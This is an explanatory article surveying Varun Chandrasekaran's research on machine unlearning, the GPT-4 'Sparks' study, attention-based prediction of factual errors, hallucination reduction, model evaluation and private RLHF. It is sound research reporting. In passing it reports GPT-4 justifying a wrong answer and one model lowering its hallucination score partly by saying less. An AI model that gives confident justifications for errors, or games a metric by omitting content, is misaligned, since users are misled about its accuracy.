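# Varun Chandrasekaran's research on the reliability, privacy and security of language models

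## Background and early work to 2023: data deletion and the GPT-4 study

Varun Chandrasekaran is a computer scientist who studies the security and privacy of machine learning. He is an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC). His recent papers are mostly about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They cover why these models get facts wrong, what private data can leak from them, and how a developer can remove data from a model after training. Almost all of this is joint work, and a student or colleague is the first author of many of the papers.

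According to his CV from late 2022, Chandrasekaran was a doctoral student at the University of Wisconsin-Madison from September 2016 to July 2022. He worked with Suman Banerjee and Somesh Jha, and his early papers dealt with face recognition, smart speakers and the theft of machine-learning models. In August 2022 he became a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in Redmond, and the CV also lists an adjunct post at UIUC from that month. He announced on his old Wisconsin page that he would start at UIUC as an assistant professor in autumn 2023. Illinois ECE's notice, *ECE welcomes seven new faculty*, describes the same path from Wisconsin through Microsoft.

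### Models, data and the demand for deletion

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To generate text, it repeatedly predicts the next token, picks one and adds it to the text. An operation called attention carries information between tokens. For the token it is processing, the model computes a score for each earlier token and mixes in their information in proportion to the scores. If a user asks for a film directed by Spielberg, attention carries information about "Spielberg" to the point where the model produces a title.

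A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training goes through the data in small batches and changes the weights slightly after each one to reduce the model's error. Each change depends on all the earlier ones, so a single record's influence spreads across the weights, and nobody can simply delete the record from the finished model.

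Privacy law made deleting data from trained models a practical problem. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) read the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the California Consumer Privacy Act and Canada's PIPEDA as giving people a right to have their personal data erased. Deleting a row from a database is easy but leaves the person exposed, because models can memorise parts of their training data and an attacker who queries the model may recover some of it. The paper assumes, without arguing the legal point, that the data must be erased from the model too.

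Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. The data to be removed is called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The standard for success is the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

A check that takes less computation is the membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether a given example was in its training data. Such attacks can work because models tend to be more confident on examples they were trained on. Some researchers count it as a sign that deletion worked if the attack no longer flags the deleted record.

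### SISA training

The surest way to delete a record from a trained model is to train a new one without it. For a large model this is slow and expensive, and a company that kept receiving deletion requests would never finish. Bourtoule and colleagues looked for a way to do less retraining. When their paper came out in December 2019, Chandrasekaran was a visiting scholar at the University of Toronto, where most of the team worked. He is one of six student authors who contributed equally.

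Under their strict definition, unlearning succeeds only if training with a record and then deleting it yields the same distribution of models as training without it. The definition compares distributions because the starting weights and the order of the data are random, so the same data can yield many different models. It rules out differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence a model, because that limit always stays above zero. If it were zero for every record, the model could learn nothing.

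Their method is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer splits the data at random into shards, trains a separate model on each in isolation, and combines the models' predictions by vote to answer a query. Each shard is further divided into slices. Its model trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on until it has trained on the whole shard. The developer saves the model's weights as a checkpoint before adding each slice. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the last checkpoint saved before that record was added.

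Take 50,000 records, 20 shards and 5 slices. Each shard holds 2,500 records and each slice 500. If the model makes one pass over the data at each stage, it processes 500, then 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500 records, or 7,500 in all. A single ordinary model with the same amount of training per record would process 150,000. The cost of one deletion then depends on where the record sat (the counts ignore the one missing record):

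| Slice holding the record | Training restarts from | Records to process | Speed-up over full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | random weights | 7,500 | 20× |
| 2 | checkpoint after slice 1 | 7,000 | 21× |
| 3 | checkpoint after slice 2 | 6,000 | 25× |
| 4 | checkpoint after slice 3 | 4,500 | 33× |
| 5 | checkpoint after slice 4 | 2,500 | 60× |

The average is 5,500 records, a speed-up of about 27 times. Most of the speed-up comes from sharding. With R slices, the average deletion takes 2/3 + 1/(3R) as long as retraining the whole shard, so slicing speeds up deletion by at most 1.5 times on average. Slicing uses extra disk space for the checkpoints but doesn't reduce accuracy, as long as total training time stays the same.

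The gain shrinks quickly when the developer handles many requests together. If K requests fall at random on S shards holding N records in total, the developer must retrain on an expected N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K records. In the example above, 20 requests require retraining on about 32,000 of the 50,000 records, and 60 requests on about 47,600. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore put the limit of useful speed-up at about three requests per shard.

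Their measured results follow this pattern. They used 20 shards of 50 slices each and deleted about 0.003% of each dataset. They measured retraining by the number of records instead of hours, after checking that the two rise together.

| Dataset | Deletion requests | Speed-up | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63× | under 2 points |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 18 | 2.45× | under 2 points |
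| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 39 | 1.36× | 19.45 points |

ImageNet's speed-up was poor mainly because of the number of deletion requests, not the difficulty of the task. Thirty-nine random requests will affect about 17 of the 20 shards, whereas eight will affect about seven. The severe drop in top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses, has a different cause: each model sees only a twentieth of the examples of each class. Averaging the models' confidence scores instead of taking a plain vote recovered some of the loss. Starting from a model already trained on public data recovered much more. With ten shards, on a dataset of 100 image classes, the top-5 gap fell below one percentage point and the top-1 gap to about four. This approach relies on nobody asking for the public data to be deleted. Even on the simple tasks, using more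 than 20 shards lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points.

Bourtoule and colleagues argue that 0.003% of a dataset is enough to be useful, because Google's published experience with the right to be forgotten suggests deletion requests for about one record per million. Google's requests concerned search results, so this is a rough guide to what a model developer would face. They also tried grouping the records most likely to be deleted into a few small shards, using three imaginary countries with different request rates. Fewer records needed retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. They warn that if people from mistreated groups are the most likely to withdraw their data, this grouping could make the model's predictions less fair.

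The proof of SISA's guarantee assumes that people choose what to delete without looking at the model, and later work showed that the guarantee can fail when they don't. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, a 2021 paper, took a variant of SISA that deletes perfectly under that assumption and constructed sequences of deletion requests, each depending on the models published so far. The resulting models differed sharply from retrained ones. This happens because the published models reflect the random split of the data into shards, so once requests depend on those models, the data left in the shards no longer amounts to a random split. The problem matters in practice because people who see a model reproduce their data are likely to ask for its deletion.

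Users also have to trust that the company really did the retraining, and Bourtoule and colleagues could suggest only that regulators audit the code. Chandrasekaran later co-wrote a paper on making deletion verifiable. Every model in the SISA experiments was a classifier, which picks a label from a fixed list rather than generating text. Later papers still refer to the method. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) criticises the resources it needs when deletion requests affect several shards at once, and *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) builds on it to remove whole classes of examples.

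### From exact to approximate deletion

SISA is a form of exact unlearning, and it requires the developer to plan for deletion before training starts. Approximate unlearning adjusts the weights of an existing model until it resembles a retrained one. This takes far less computation, but by 2021 each research team had its own definition of "resembles". Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, tried to find one measure that would cover most of the others. Chandrasekaran was the third of four authors, and the paper appeared at a European security conference in June 2022.

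They chose verification error, the straight-line distance between the weights of the unlearned model and those of a retrained one. If it is zero, the two models are identical, and as it shrinks, their outputs converge. Measuring it requires the retrained model, which would make unlearning unnecessary, so they set out to estimate it from the mathematics of training.

The standard training procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step it computes the gradient g, the direction in weight space in which the error rises fastest, and moves the weights w a small distance the other way:

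wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · g(wₜ, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the batch of data at step t and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. What makes deletion hard is that g depends on wₜ, which already carries the influence of every earlier batch. Thudi and colleagues "unroll" the chain. Using a Taylor expansion, they rewrite each gradient as the gradient at the starting weights w₀ plus a correction:

wₜ ≈ w₀ − η · [g(w₀, x₀) + g(w₀, x₁) + … + g(w₀, xₜ₋₁)] + corrections

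Each batch contributes a separate term to the bracket, and the order of the batches does not matter. A record can therefore be removed from that part by computing its gradient at w₀ and adding it back once for each pass that training made over the data. This method, called single gradient unlearning, takes about as much computation as one small training step.

The corrections are where records interact, each one altering the effect of those that came after it. Stripping a record out of them would take at least one gradient-sized computation for every step of training, which with a batch size of one is as expensive as training again. So the method leaves them in, and the authors estimate how large they are. The result is the unlearning error:

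e = η² · σ · ‖wₜ − w₀‖ · (t − 1)/2

Here σ is how sharply the error surface curves, on average, during training, and ‖wₜ − w₀‖ is the distance the weights have moved. Unlearning is harder the longer a model has trained and the further its weights have moved. A developer can compute e before receiving any deletion request. But the formula doesn't include the record to be deleted, so e is the same for every record, even if some are harder to delete than others.

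The estimate tracked the real distance well. On ResNet-18, a standard image network, the correlation between unlearning error and verification error was 0.93 to 0.97 as training length varied. It was 0.81 for VGG-19, another image network, as the training penalty described below varied, and 0.998 for DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The relation also held broadly across 160 training set-ups. These tests removed a single batch, and the underlying proofs assume batches of one record, which nobody uses in practice.

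Because the error grows as the weights move further from their starting point, the team added a training penalty that discourages the model's raw output scores from spreading far apart, which keeps the weights closer to that point. On the film reviews, a moderate penalty cut verification error from 4.35 to 0.57 while accuracy stayed at about 92%. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy to 85% and reduced the error little further. The image models lost more accuracy. ResNet-18's unlearning error fell by about a quarter, from 132 to 98, while its accuracy dropped four points. The strongest setting cut the error to 11.5 but reduced accuracy to 35%.

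Thudi and colleagues also questioned membership inference as a test of deletion. They trained 27 sets of models, applied an existing unlearning method that its inventors had evaluated with membership inference attacks, and compared the attack's score for the deleted record with the verification error. The correlations were −0.29 and −0.02 on the two image datasets, so a good score did not indicate that the weights were close to those of a retrained model. This does not show which measure is better because, as they note, rearranging a network's internal units can change the weights greatly without changing any output, so a large verification error may be harmless. Chandrasekaran's Illinois group returned to approximate unlearning in 2025 with a method called AMUN.

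### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

Chandrasekaran's best-known paper by far dates from his time at Microsoft. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence: Early experiments with GPT-4" appeared in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him second of fourteen authors, but the names are in alphabetical order, so his position doesn't indicate his share of the work. The lead author was Sébastien Bubeck, who ran a machine-learning group at Microsoft Research.

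The team had months of access to an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet tuned to avoid hate speech and misinformation. Cade Metz described their tests in a May 2023 *New York Times* article, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*. They asked the model how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and it proposed laying the eggs in rows on the book with the laptop flat on top. They also asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes. They had it draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for technical diagrams, then deleted the code for the horn and asked it to put the horn back, which it did.

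In an interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck explained why the study improvised its tests instead of relying on standard machine-learning benchmarks. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, so GPT-4 might already have seen any published test. It could even reproduce a code that Google had hidden in one benchmark to detect this kind of leak. Exams for people have a different flaw, because they don't test abilities that people can be assumed to have, such as remembering things from one day to the next. GPT-4 beat every human score on a mock Amazon programming interview, but Bubeck thought it misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire it. He preferred creative questions whose answers nobody was likely to have posted online.

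The researchers concluded from about 155 pages of such trials that GPT-4 was an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do whatever the human mind can. Critics first objected to the method. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called the paper an example of big companies using the research format for publicity, and noted that its introduction describes the approach as subjective and informal. Microsoft was also not a neutral examiner, since it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Outsiders could not repeat the tests because the public had access only to the tuned version, which Microsoft said was less capable.

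The scientist and author Gary Marcus objected that the claim was too vague to be wrong, and asked whether a calculator might also count as an early and incomplete AGI. His stronger objection was that without the training data, nobody can tell whether a model worked out an answer or had seen something close to it before. Bubeck's argument against benchmarks also applies to his own questions, though less strongly. He was sure that no TikZ unicorn existed online, and asking the model to restore the missing horn was a good control, since doing so takes some understanding of which lines of code draw which parts. But the evidence is still a set of striking examples, with no count of how often the model failed on comparable ones. OpenAI never released the version the team tested, so nobody can now supply that count.

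Bubeck and Peter Lee told Metz that they had been unsure how to describe what they saw, and chose "sparks" partly because the word would catch other researchers' imagination. Ece Kamar, a co-author, said that the behaviour was not always consistent. In the interview Bubeck called intelligence very hard to define and listed what GPT-4 lacked: it kept no memory between sessions, could not easily learn a new concept, and did not plan ahead. When asked which single digit to change in a sum to reach a given result, it guessed, and then gave a justification for the wrong answer. It also could not prove theorems that people could not prove, which Bubeck thought would be the clearest test. He wondered what it would mean if a later model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and software confirmed the proof, but no human could understand its concepts.

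Bubeck also admitted that GPT-4 still made things up. When asked where to find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, it named gate C2 instead of B3, and Bubeck said that nobody yet knew how to fix such errors. Six months after "Sparks", Chandrasekaran and two of his "Sparks" co-authors, Kamar and Hamid Palangi, helped write a study that looked for signs of such errors in a model's attention.

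## Factual errors as unmet constraints, 2023 to 2025

*Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens inside a language model when it gets a fact wrong, whereas earlier research on how models recall facts had mostly studied cases where the model was right. The lead author was Mert Yuksekgonul of Stanford University. The paper lists Chandrasekaran's affiliation as Illinois, but according to a footnote he did the work at Microsoft Research.

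The team treats a factual question as a set of constraints, the conditions that a correct answer must meet. A request for an Oscar-winning film directed by Spielberg has two. Formally, a question is a set of pairs (C₁, V₁), …, (C_K, V_K), where C_k is the tokens that name the constraint, such as "Spielberg", and V_k is a verifier that returns 1 if the answer meets that constraint and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is a factual error if any verifier returns 0. *Schindler's List* passes both checks. *Hook*, which Spielberg directed but which won no Oscar, passes only the Spielberg check, a partial success that a single right-or-wrong grade would not record.

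### What makes a question hard

The experiments used Llama-2, a family of models whose weights Meta had released, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights (7B, 13B and 70B). In one test the models had to give the birth years of 13,631 basketball players. The team measured each player's popularity by the number of links from their entry in Wikidata, a public database, to pages about them on Wikipedia and related sites. Accuracy rose steeply with popularity:

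| Links | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| 11–20 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 21–30 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 31–40 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| over 40 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Most of the players are obscure, so the 7B model got only 18% of all the birth years right. The link count is a proxy for how often a name appeared in the training data, which Meta had not published.

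Questions with fewer possible answers were also harder. The team asked the models for a word that starts with one given letter and ends with another, using every pair of letters. From the fifth of questions with the most possible answers to the fifth with the fewest, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 0.31 to 0.10 and the 70B model's from 0.42 to 0.12. Yuksekgonul and colleagues conclude that larger models do better at every level of difficulty, but in the hardest fifth the 13B model scored 0.14, slightly above the 70B model. Spelling may matter here as much as the number of answers, since the 7B model got the first letter right 93% of the time but the last letter only 23%.

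### Attention from the question to the answer

Earlier studies suggest that when a model correctly completes "LeBron James professionally plays", for example, it retrieves "basketball" while processing the name. Attention then carries that information to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the next word. If little information reaches the last token, the model may be guessing.

To measure the flow, the team looked at each attention head. A head is one of many units in every layer that perform the attention operation in parallel. In a given head, the last token receives this contribution from a constraint token:

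a = A · (x W_V) W_O

Here x is the vector (a list of numbers) representing the constraint token at that point in the model. W_V and W_O are matrices, learned in training, that convert x into the information to pass on. A is the attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of that information reaches the last token. The length of the vector a gives the size of the contribution. When a name spans several tokens, the team uses the largest value, because the name's last token isn't always the most important. In "Kelly Oubre Jr.", for example, most of the attention goes to "Oubre".

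They then sorted the birth-year questions by the total contribution across all layers and split them into fifths:

| Attention to the player's name | 13B accuracy | 70B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Second | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Fourth | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Highest fifth | 0.65 | 0.91 |

The link is strong but imperfect. The 13B model got 35% of the answers wrong even in the fifth of cases where attention to the name was strongest.

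The link between attention and accuracy is also only a correlation. The team left it to future work to test whether altering the attention changes the answers. Chandrasekaran's Illinois group later built ATLAS, which alters attention to reduce biased output. Popularity could explain much of the pattern, because a model may attend strongly to any name that appeared often in its training data and also answer more accurately about that person. Attention weights alone predicted a player's popularity with a rank correlation of at least 0.65.

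### SAT Probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal signals to predict something about its behaviour. The team's version, SAT Probe, estimates the probability that the model's answer will meet constraint k:

P(Vₖ = 1) = σ(w · Aₖ + b)

Aₖ lists the attention weights from the constraint to the last token, one for every head in every layer, which is 1,024 for the 7B model and 5,120 for the 70B. The vector w holds a coefficient for each weight, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into a probability. The team fits w and b by logistic regression on questions it has already graded, with a penalty that pushes many coefficients to zero.

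For a question with several constraints, the probe multiplies the probabilities. Suppose the film question gives a total of 2.2 for "Spielberg" and 0.4 for the Oscar. The function σ turns these into 0.9 and 0.6, so the estimated chance that the whole answer is right is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Multiplying assumes the two constraints succeed or fail independently. If they don't, the true figure could be between 0.50 and 0.60. The assumption matters more when both probabilities are moderate. Two constraints at 0.6 give 0.36, but the true figure could be between 0.20 and 0.60.

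A developer can also use the separate probabilities to see which part of the answer to check, here the Oscar. But the tokens that name each constraint have to be identified before the probe can be used. The team knew which tokens these were because it had written the questions from templates. For a question in a user's own words, another program would first have to find them, and the paper does not test one.

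The main obvious rival is the model's own confidence, the probability it assigns to the answer it gives. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the two on ten datasets with more than 40,000 questions in all. Seven datasets have one constraint per question and three have two. The score is AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results for the 70B model:

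| Question | SAT Probe | Confidence | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Football team's founding year | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Film's director | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Song's performer | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Person's mother tongue | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Person's citizenship | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Organisation's headquarters | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
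| Book by author and year | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Nobel winner by birthplace | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Word by first and last letter | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The paper describes confidence alone as slightly better than attention alone. Across the three model sizes, confidence does better in 14 of the 21 single-constraint comparisons, by one to ten points. The attention probe does better in six, all on mother tongue and citizenship, by nine to twenty points, so the two are about equal on average. Combining them usually works best, because they make different mistakes. The probe also does better than popularity wherever the team could compare them, though at 70B its lead on founding years was one point. So attention carries some information that the link count misses, although a better measure of how often a name appeared in training might do as well as the probe.

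Even a good ranking can leave many errors among the answers rated highest. In the fifth of the 70B model's birth-year answers that SAT Probe rated most reliable, 6% were wrong, compared with 73% in the fifth it rated least reliable. For the 7B model, 47% of the answers in the top-rated fifth were wrong.

Grading adds some noise to all these scores. For single-constraint questions, the answer had to begin with exactly the expected tokens, so a correct answer in different words counted as an error. The team tried to prevent this by starting the reply for the model with words such as "The player was born in". That made a date the natural next word but left little room for a reply like "I don't know". For books and Nobel winners, GPT-3.5 checked the answers against lists from Wikidata.

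The probe has one practical advantage over confidence: it uses attention from before the model has produced any of its answer, and it can work from the early layers alone. With the two smaller models, stopping the computation partway saved half the running time on failed questions in most datasets, with no loss of average performance. With the 70B model, prediction from the early layers was somewhat less accurate. A system that stops early still has to decline the question or pass it to a stronger model, and it will sometimes abandon a question that the model would have answered correctly.

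A single probe trained on a mixture of question types did nearly as well as separate probes on the 7B model, but noticeably worse on the 70B model. There, the score for song performers fell from 0.79 to 0.69, and the score for founding years fell to 0.71, below the 0.76 obtained from popularity alone. The mixture contained the same kinds of question as the test, so the result does not show that one probe could handle new kinds.

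All of this evidence comes from Llama-2, a family of models released in 2023. A developer would have to fit a new probe for each model and would need access to its weights. The experiments also did not cover models that write out their reasoning before they answer, as many current ones do. Their final answers may draw more on that reasoning than on the original question, so attention to the question's tokens could be a weaker signal.

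### KITAB: constraints on a list of books

Outside researchers can see the answers of a model such as GPT-4 but not its attention. *KITAB* (Abdin, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea of constraints using only the answers. Chandrasekaran was the third of eight authors, most of them at Microsoft Research. The dataset has 12,989 queries about 611 writers. A typical query asks for all the books by Toni Morrison first published between 1970 and 1980. Others restrict the first or last letter of the title, its number of words, or whether it contains the name of a person or city. About a third of the queries combine two such conditions.

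The team asked each question in several ways to find out where the models failed. The model answered from memory, or first listed all the author's books and then filtered its own list, or received the full list in the prompt and only had to filter it. These are GPT-4's results for queries with one condition besides the author:

| | From memory | Own list first | Full list supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
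| Listed books not by the author | 26% | 33% | 0% |
| Listed books by the author that meet the condition | 51% | 49% | 78% |
| Listed books by the author that fail it | 24% | 19% | 21% |
| Share of the correct books found | 24% | 26% | 70% |
| Answers with no errors or omissions | 8% | 8% | 31% |

Giving GPT-4 the list of the author's books removed the invented and misattributed books from its answers, but more than two-thirds of the answers were still wrong or incomplete, so retrieving the right documents did not solve the problem. Having GPT-4 make its own list first didn't help, because 42% of the books it listed were not by the author and it could not correct those errors afterwards.

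The last-letter condition was especially hard. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a single title ended in a given letter 80% of the time. When it had to pick such titles from a supplied list, only 31% of its choices met the condition, compared with 79% for first letters. Abdin and colleagues suggest that the model has to look several tokens ahead to determine how a title will end.

Popularity mattered less here than for birth years. The share of books by the wrong author dropped sharply once an author had more than about ten Wikidata links, then levelled off. The other scores showed no clear improvement with popularity. Knowing more about an author seems to help a model recall the author's books but not filter them by the constraints in the question.

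The scoring was generous, accepting near matches to a title and word counts that were off by one. Some books were missing from the database, but a manual check found that this could have affected fewer than 5% of GPT-4's queries. A short program could apply several of the conditions without error, but the team did not let the models write one because it wanted to test their unaided ability. The scores come from two 2023 models and are weak evidence about current systems that can search and run code. The method for building the dataset remains more useful, since it can generate new queries about other authors if the published ones leak into training data.

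### Training on made-up tasks

Models also add false details when they summarise a document that contains everything they need. This is difficult to train out because checking each summary against its source is slow and expensive. In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023) trained models on an artificial task where checking is trivial. Chandrasekaran also contributed to this work at Microsoft Research.

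In this task, the model receives a list of random names and must find, for example, the first five that start with E. Any name in the answer that is not on the list is a hallucination, which a simple program can detect. The two models tested, Orca and Vicuna, each have 13 billion weights. Before training, they gave the exact answer less than 1% of the time and used only names on the list less than 17% of the time.

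The method, called SynTra, can train an addition to the system message (the standing instructions that precede a user's prompt) without changing the model's weights. The addition is made of numbers fed directly into the model instead of words, so ordinary training methods can adjust it. A model trained on the names task alone also learns quirks of that task. For instance, the correct answers never contain a line break, and the model starts to avoid line breaks everywhere. To prevent this, half of the training objective rewards the model for leaving its answers to 50,000 unrelated prompts unchanged.

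The team then measured how often GPT-4, acting as a judge, found an unsupported statement in the models' output on three realistic tasks. All the trained versions below used the unrelated prompts as well:

| Model and task | Original | Trained system message | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca, answers from search results | 12.2% | 10.5% | 19.6% |
| Orca, meeting summaries | 18.1% | 15.8% | 28.0% |
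| Orca, clinical reports | 47.0% | 28.6% | 47.0% |
| Vicuna, answers from search results | 26.2% | 24.6% | 21.1% |
| Vicuna, meeting summaries | 31.4% | 33.3% | 29.4% |
| Vicuna, clinical reports | 50.2% | 42.3% | 50.5% |

Training the system message lowered the average hallucination rate from 25.8% to 18.3% for Orca and from 35.9% to 33.4% for Vicuna. Most of the gain came from clinical reports, and Vicuna's meeting summaries got slightly worse. Training all of Orca's weights made it hallucinate more on two of the tasks, though it improved on the names task. Jones and colleagues tuned the training settings only on Orca, which may partly explain Vicuna's weaker results.

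A model could also score better by saying less. To test this, the team counted the medical terms and other named items in the clinical reports. Orca's reports had 19% fewer items that were absent from the source conversation and only 1% fewer that were present in it, so Orca did become more accurate. Vicuna's had 32% fewer unsupported items but also 15% fewer supported ones, so part of its improvement came from leaving things out. The team does not know which features of the names task make the training carry over to real documents. It also tried two other artificial tasks, reversing a sentence and interleaving two sentences, but they produced errors that didn't look like hallucinations.

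### What an average score hides

Like Bubeck, the KITAB team worried that published benchmarks had leaked into training data. The later paper *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) makes a different criticism, arguing that averaging results into a single accuracy figure hides differences that would matter to someone choosing a model. Chandrasekaran co-wrote it, with both Microsoft and Illinois as his affiliations.

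They took 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks and had GPT-4o write a step-by-step solution to each, naming the skill used at every step. They then grouped questions from different benchmarks by skill, which produced 278 groups of at least 100 questions each. To check the labels, they mixed them with randomly chosen skills and asked three other models which ones were relevant. The models accepted 94.1% of the real labels, and people who checked a smaller sample accepted 95.7%. The labels were about as reliable on questions GPT-4o answered wrongly, which matters because the hardest questions are often the most informative.

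GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored within 0.4% of each other overall but differed by as much as 20% on particular skills. Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. The team could not explain these differences because the companies do not disclose their training data. Some of the widest gaps will also be partly due to chance, which can shift a score by several points in a group of 100 questions. Picking the extremes from hundreds of groups tends to select scores that chance has raised or lowered.

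To test whether the differences were real, Moayeri and colleagues sent each question to whichever of the three models had done best on the relevant skills in all the other questions. Accuracy rose by up to 3.2% over using any one model, and by 3.5 to 6.8% on MMLU-Pro, a text-only benchmark. Most of the other questions involved images, so the skill scores carried over to a different kind of test. The gains were much smaller than the largest gaps between the models. The method also relied on GPT-4o having already written a solution to every question, so a system meant to save money would need a cheaper way to identify the skills.

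## Privacy, biased output and safer code, 2023 to 2026

While the work on factual errors continued, Chandrasekaran's group at Illinois began publishing on other problems with language models. The first of these papers is about the people whose feedback helps train a chatbot.

### Private training on human feedback

After pre-training a chatbot on public text, its developer trains it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. If this material comes from real users, the model may memorise one person's messages and repeat them to somebody else. In *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) carried out this further training under differential privacy. Fan Wu of Illinois did the work during a Microsoft internship, and the paper gives Chandrasekaran's affiliation as Illinois.

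The limit that differential privacy sets on any one record's influence has an exact form. Let M be the training procedure, D₁ and D₂ two datasets that differ in one record, and S any set of models that training might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-private if it always satisfies

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller one means stronger protection. At ε = 1, adding or removing a record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. At ε = 4 the factor is about 55, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000. These are worst cases, and actual leakage may be far lower. The team set δ to one divided by the number of records. This is lenient, because a procedure that published one random record in full could satisfy the definition at that level. According to the paper, a stricter δ would raise ε only slightly.

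To meet the definition, the team changed gradient descent to compute a separate gradient for each record and shorten any that exceeds a fixed length. This limits how far any one record can move the weights. The procedure then adds random noise to hide the influence that remains.

The training has three stages. The model first learns to imitate reference answers. A copy of it then learns to score any answer, using people's choices between pairs of answers as training data. This score is called the reward. In the last stage, the model writes its own answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its weights to increase the reward, with a penalty for moving far from the first-stage model.

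The team made all three stages private, even though only the final model is released. The reward model affects every step of the last stage, so if its own training weren't private, each gradient in that stage would depend on all the preference records. The standard calculation of ε assumes that a gradient depends only on the records in its batch. The team also gave each stage separate data, so that ε for the whole process is no larger than for one stage. This assumes that nobody contributes to more than one stage, and a person who wrote many of the records gets weaker protection than ε suggests.

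The experiments used three sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The largest has 774 million weights, about a ninth as many as the smallest Llama-2. In one task the model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a ready-made sentiment classifier supplying the reward. In the other it summarised Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on human comparisons that OpenAI had published. The table gives the average reward:

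| Task and model | Before training | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | −0.30 | 1.47 | 2.35 | 2.74 | 2.81 | 3.10 |
| Reviews, Medium | −0.28 | 2.39 | 2.60 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.45 |
| Reviews, Large | −0.24 | 0.71 | 1.91 | 3.20 | 3.38 | 3.32 |
| Summaries, GPT-2 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 1.53 |
| Summaries, Medium | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.76 |
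| Summaries, Large | −0.06 | 0.40 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.49 |

Privacy reduced performance only slightly on the reviews once ε reached 4, but much more on the summaries, the only task that used human preferences. At ε = 1, the reinforcement learning stage left all three models with lower rewards on the summaries than they had after the first stage. The Large model's poor review score at ε = 1 may simply be due to the team having tuned its settings at ε = 4.

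The reward is also a narrow measure. For example, given the opening "I am not a fan of Sean Penn", the private Large model generated a heart and called the film great. Wu and colleagues expected privacy to reduce performance less in larger models, and at ε = 4 the Large model did lose the least on both tasks. They lacked the computing power to test anything larger, so the paper shows that private alignment can work, but not how much performance a modern chatbot would lose.

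### Generative monoculture

GPT-2 had to be trained to write glowing reviews. Chatbots turned out to write them without being asked, as Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran found in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024). Their term "generative monoculture" means that a model's output for some task is less varied than the human writing it learned from. Formally, they choose an attribute h, such as the sentiment of a review, and a measure of spread, such as entropy or standard deviation. There is monoculture if

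spread of h(model output) < spread of h(human source data)

The definition applies to one attribute at a time, so a model can be narrow in sentiment and varied in vocabulary.

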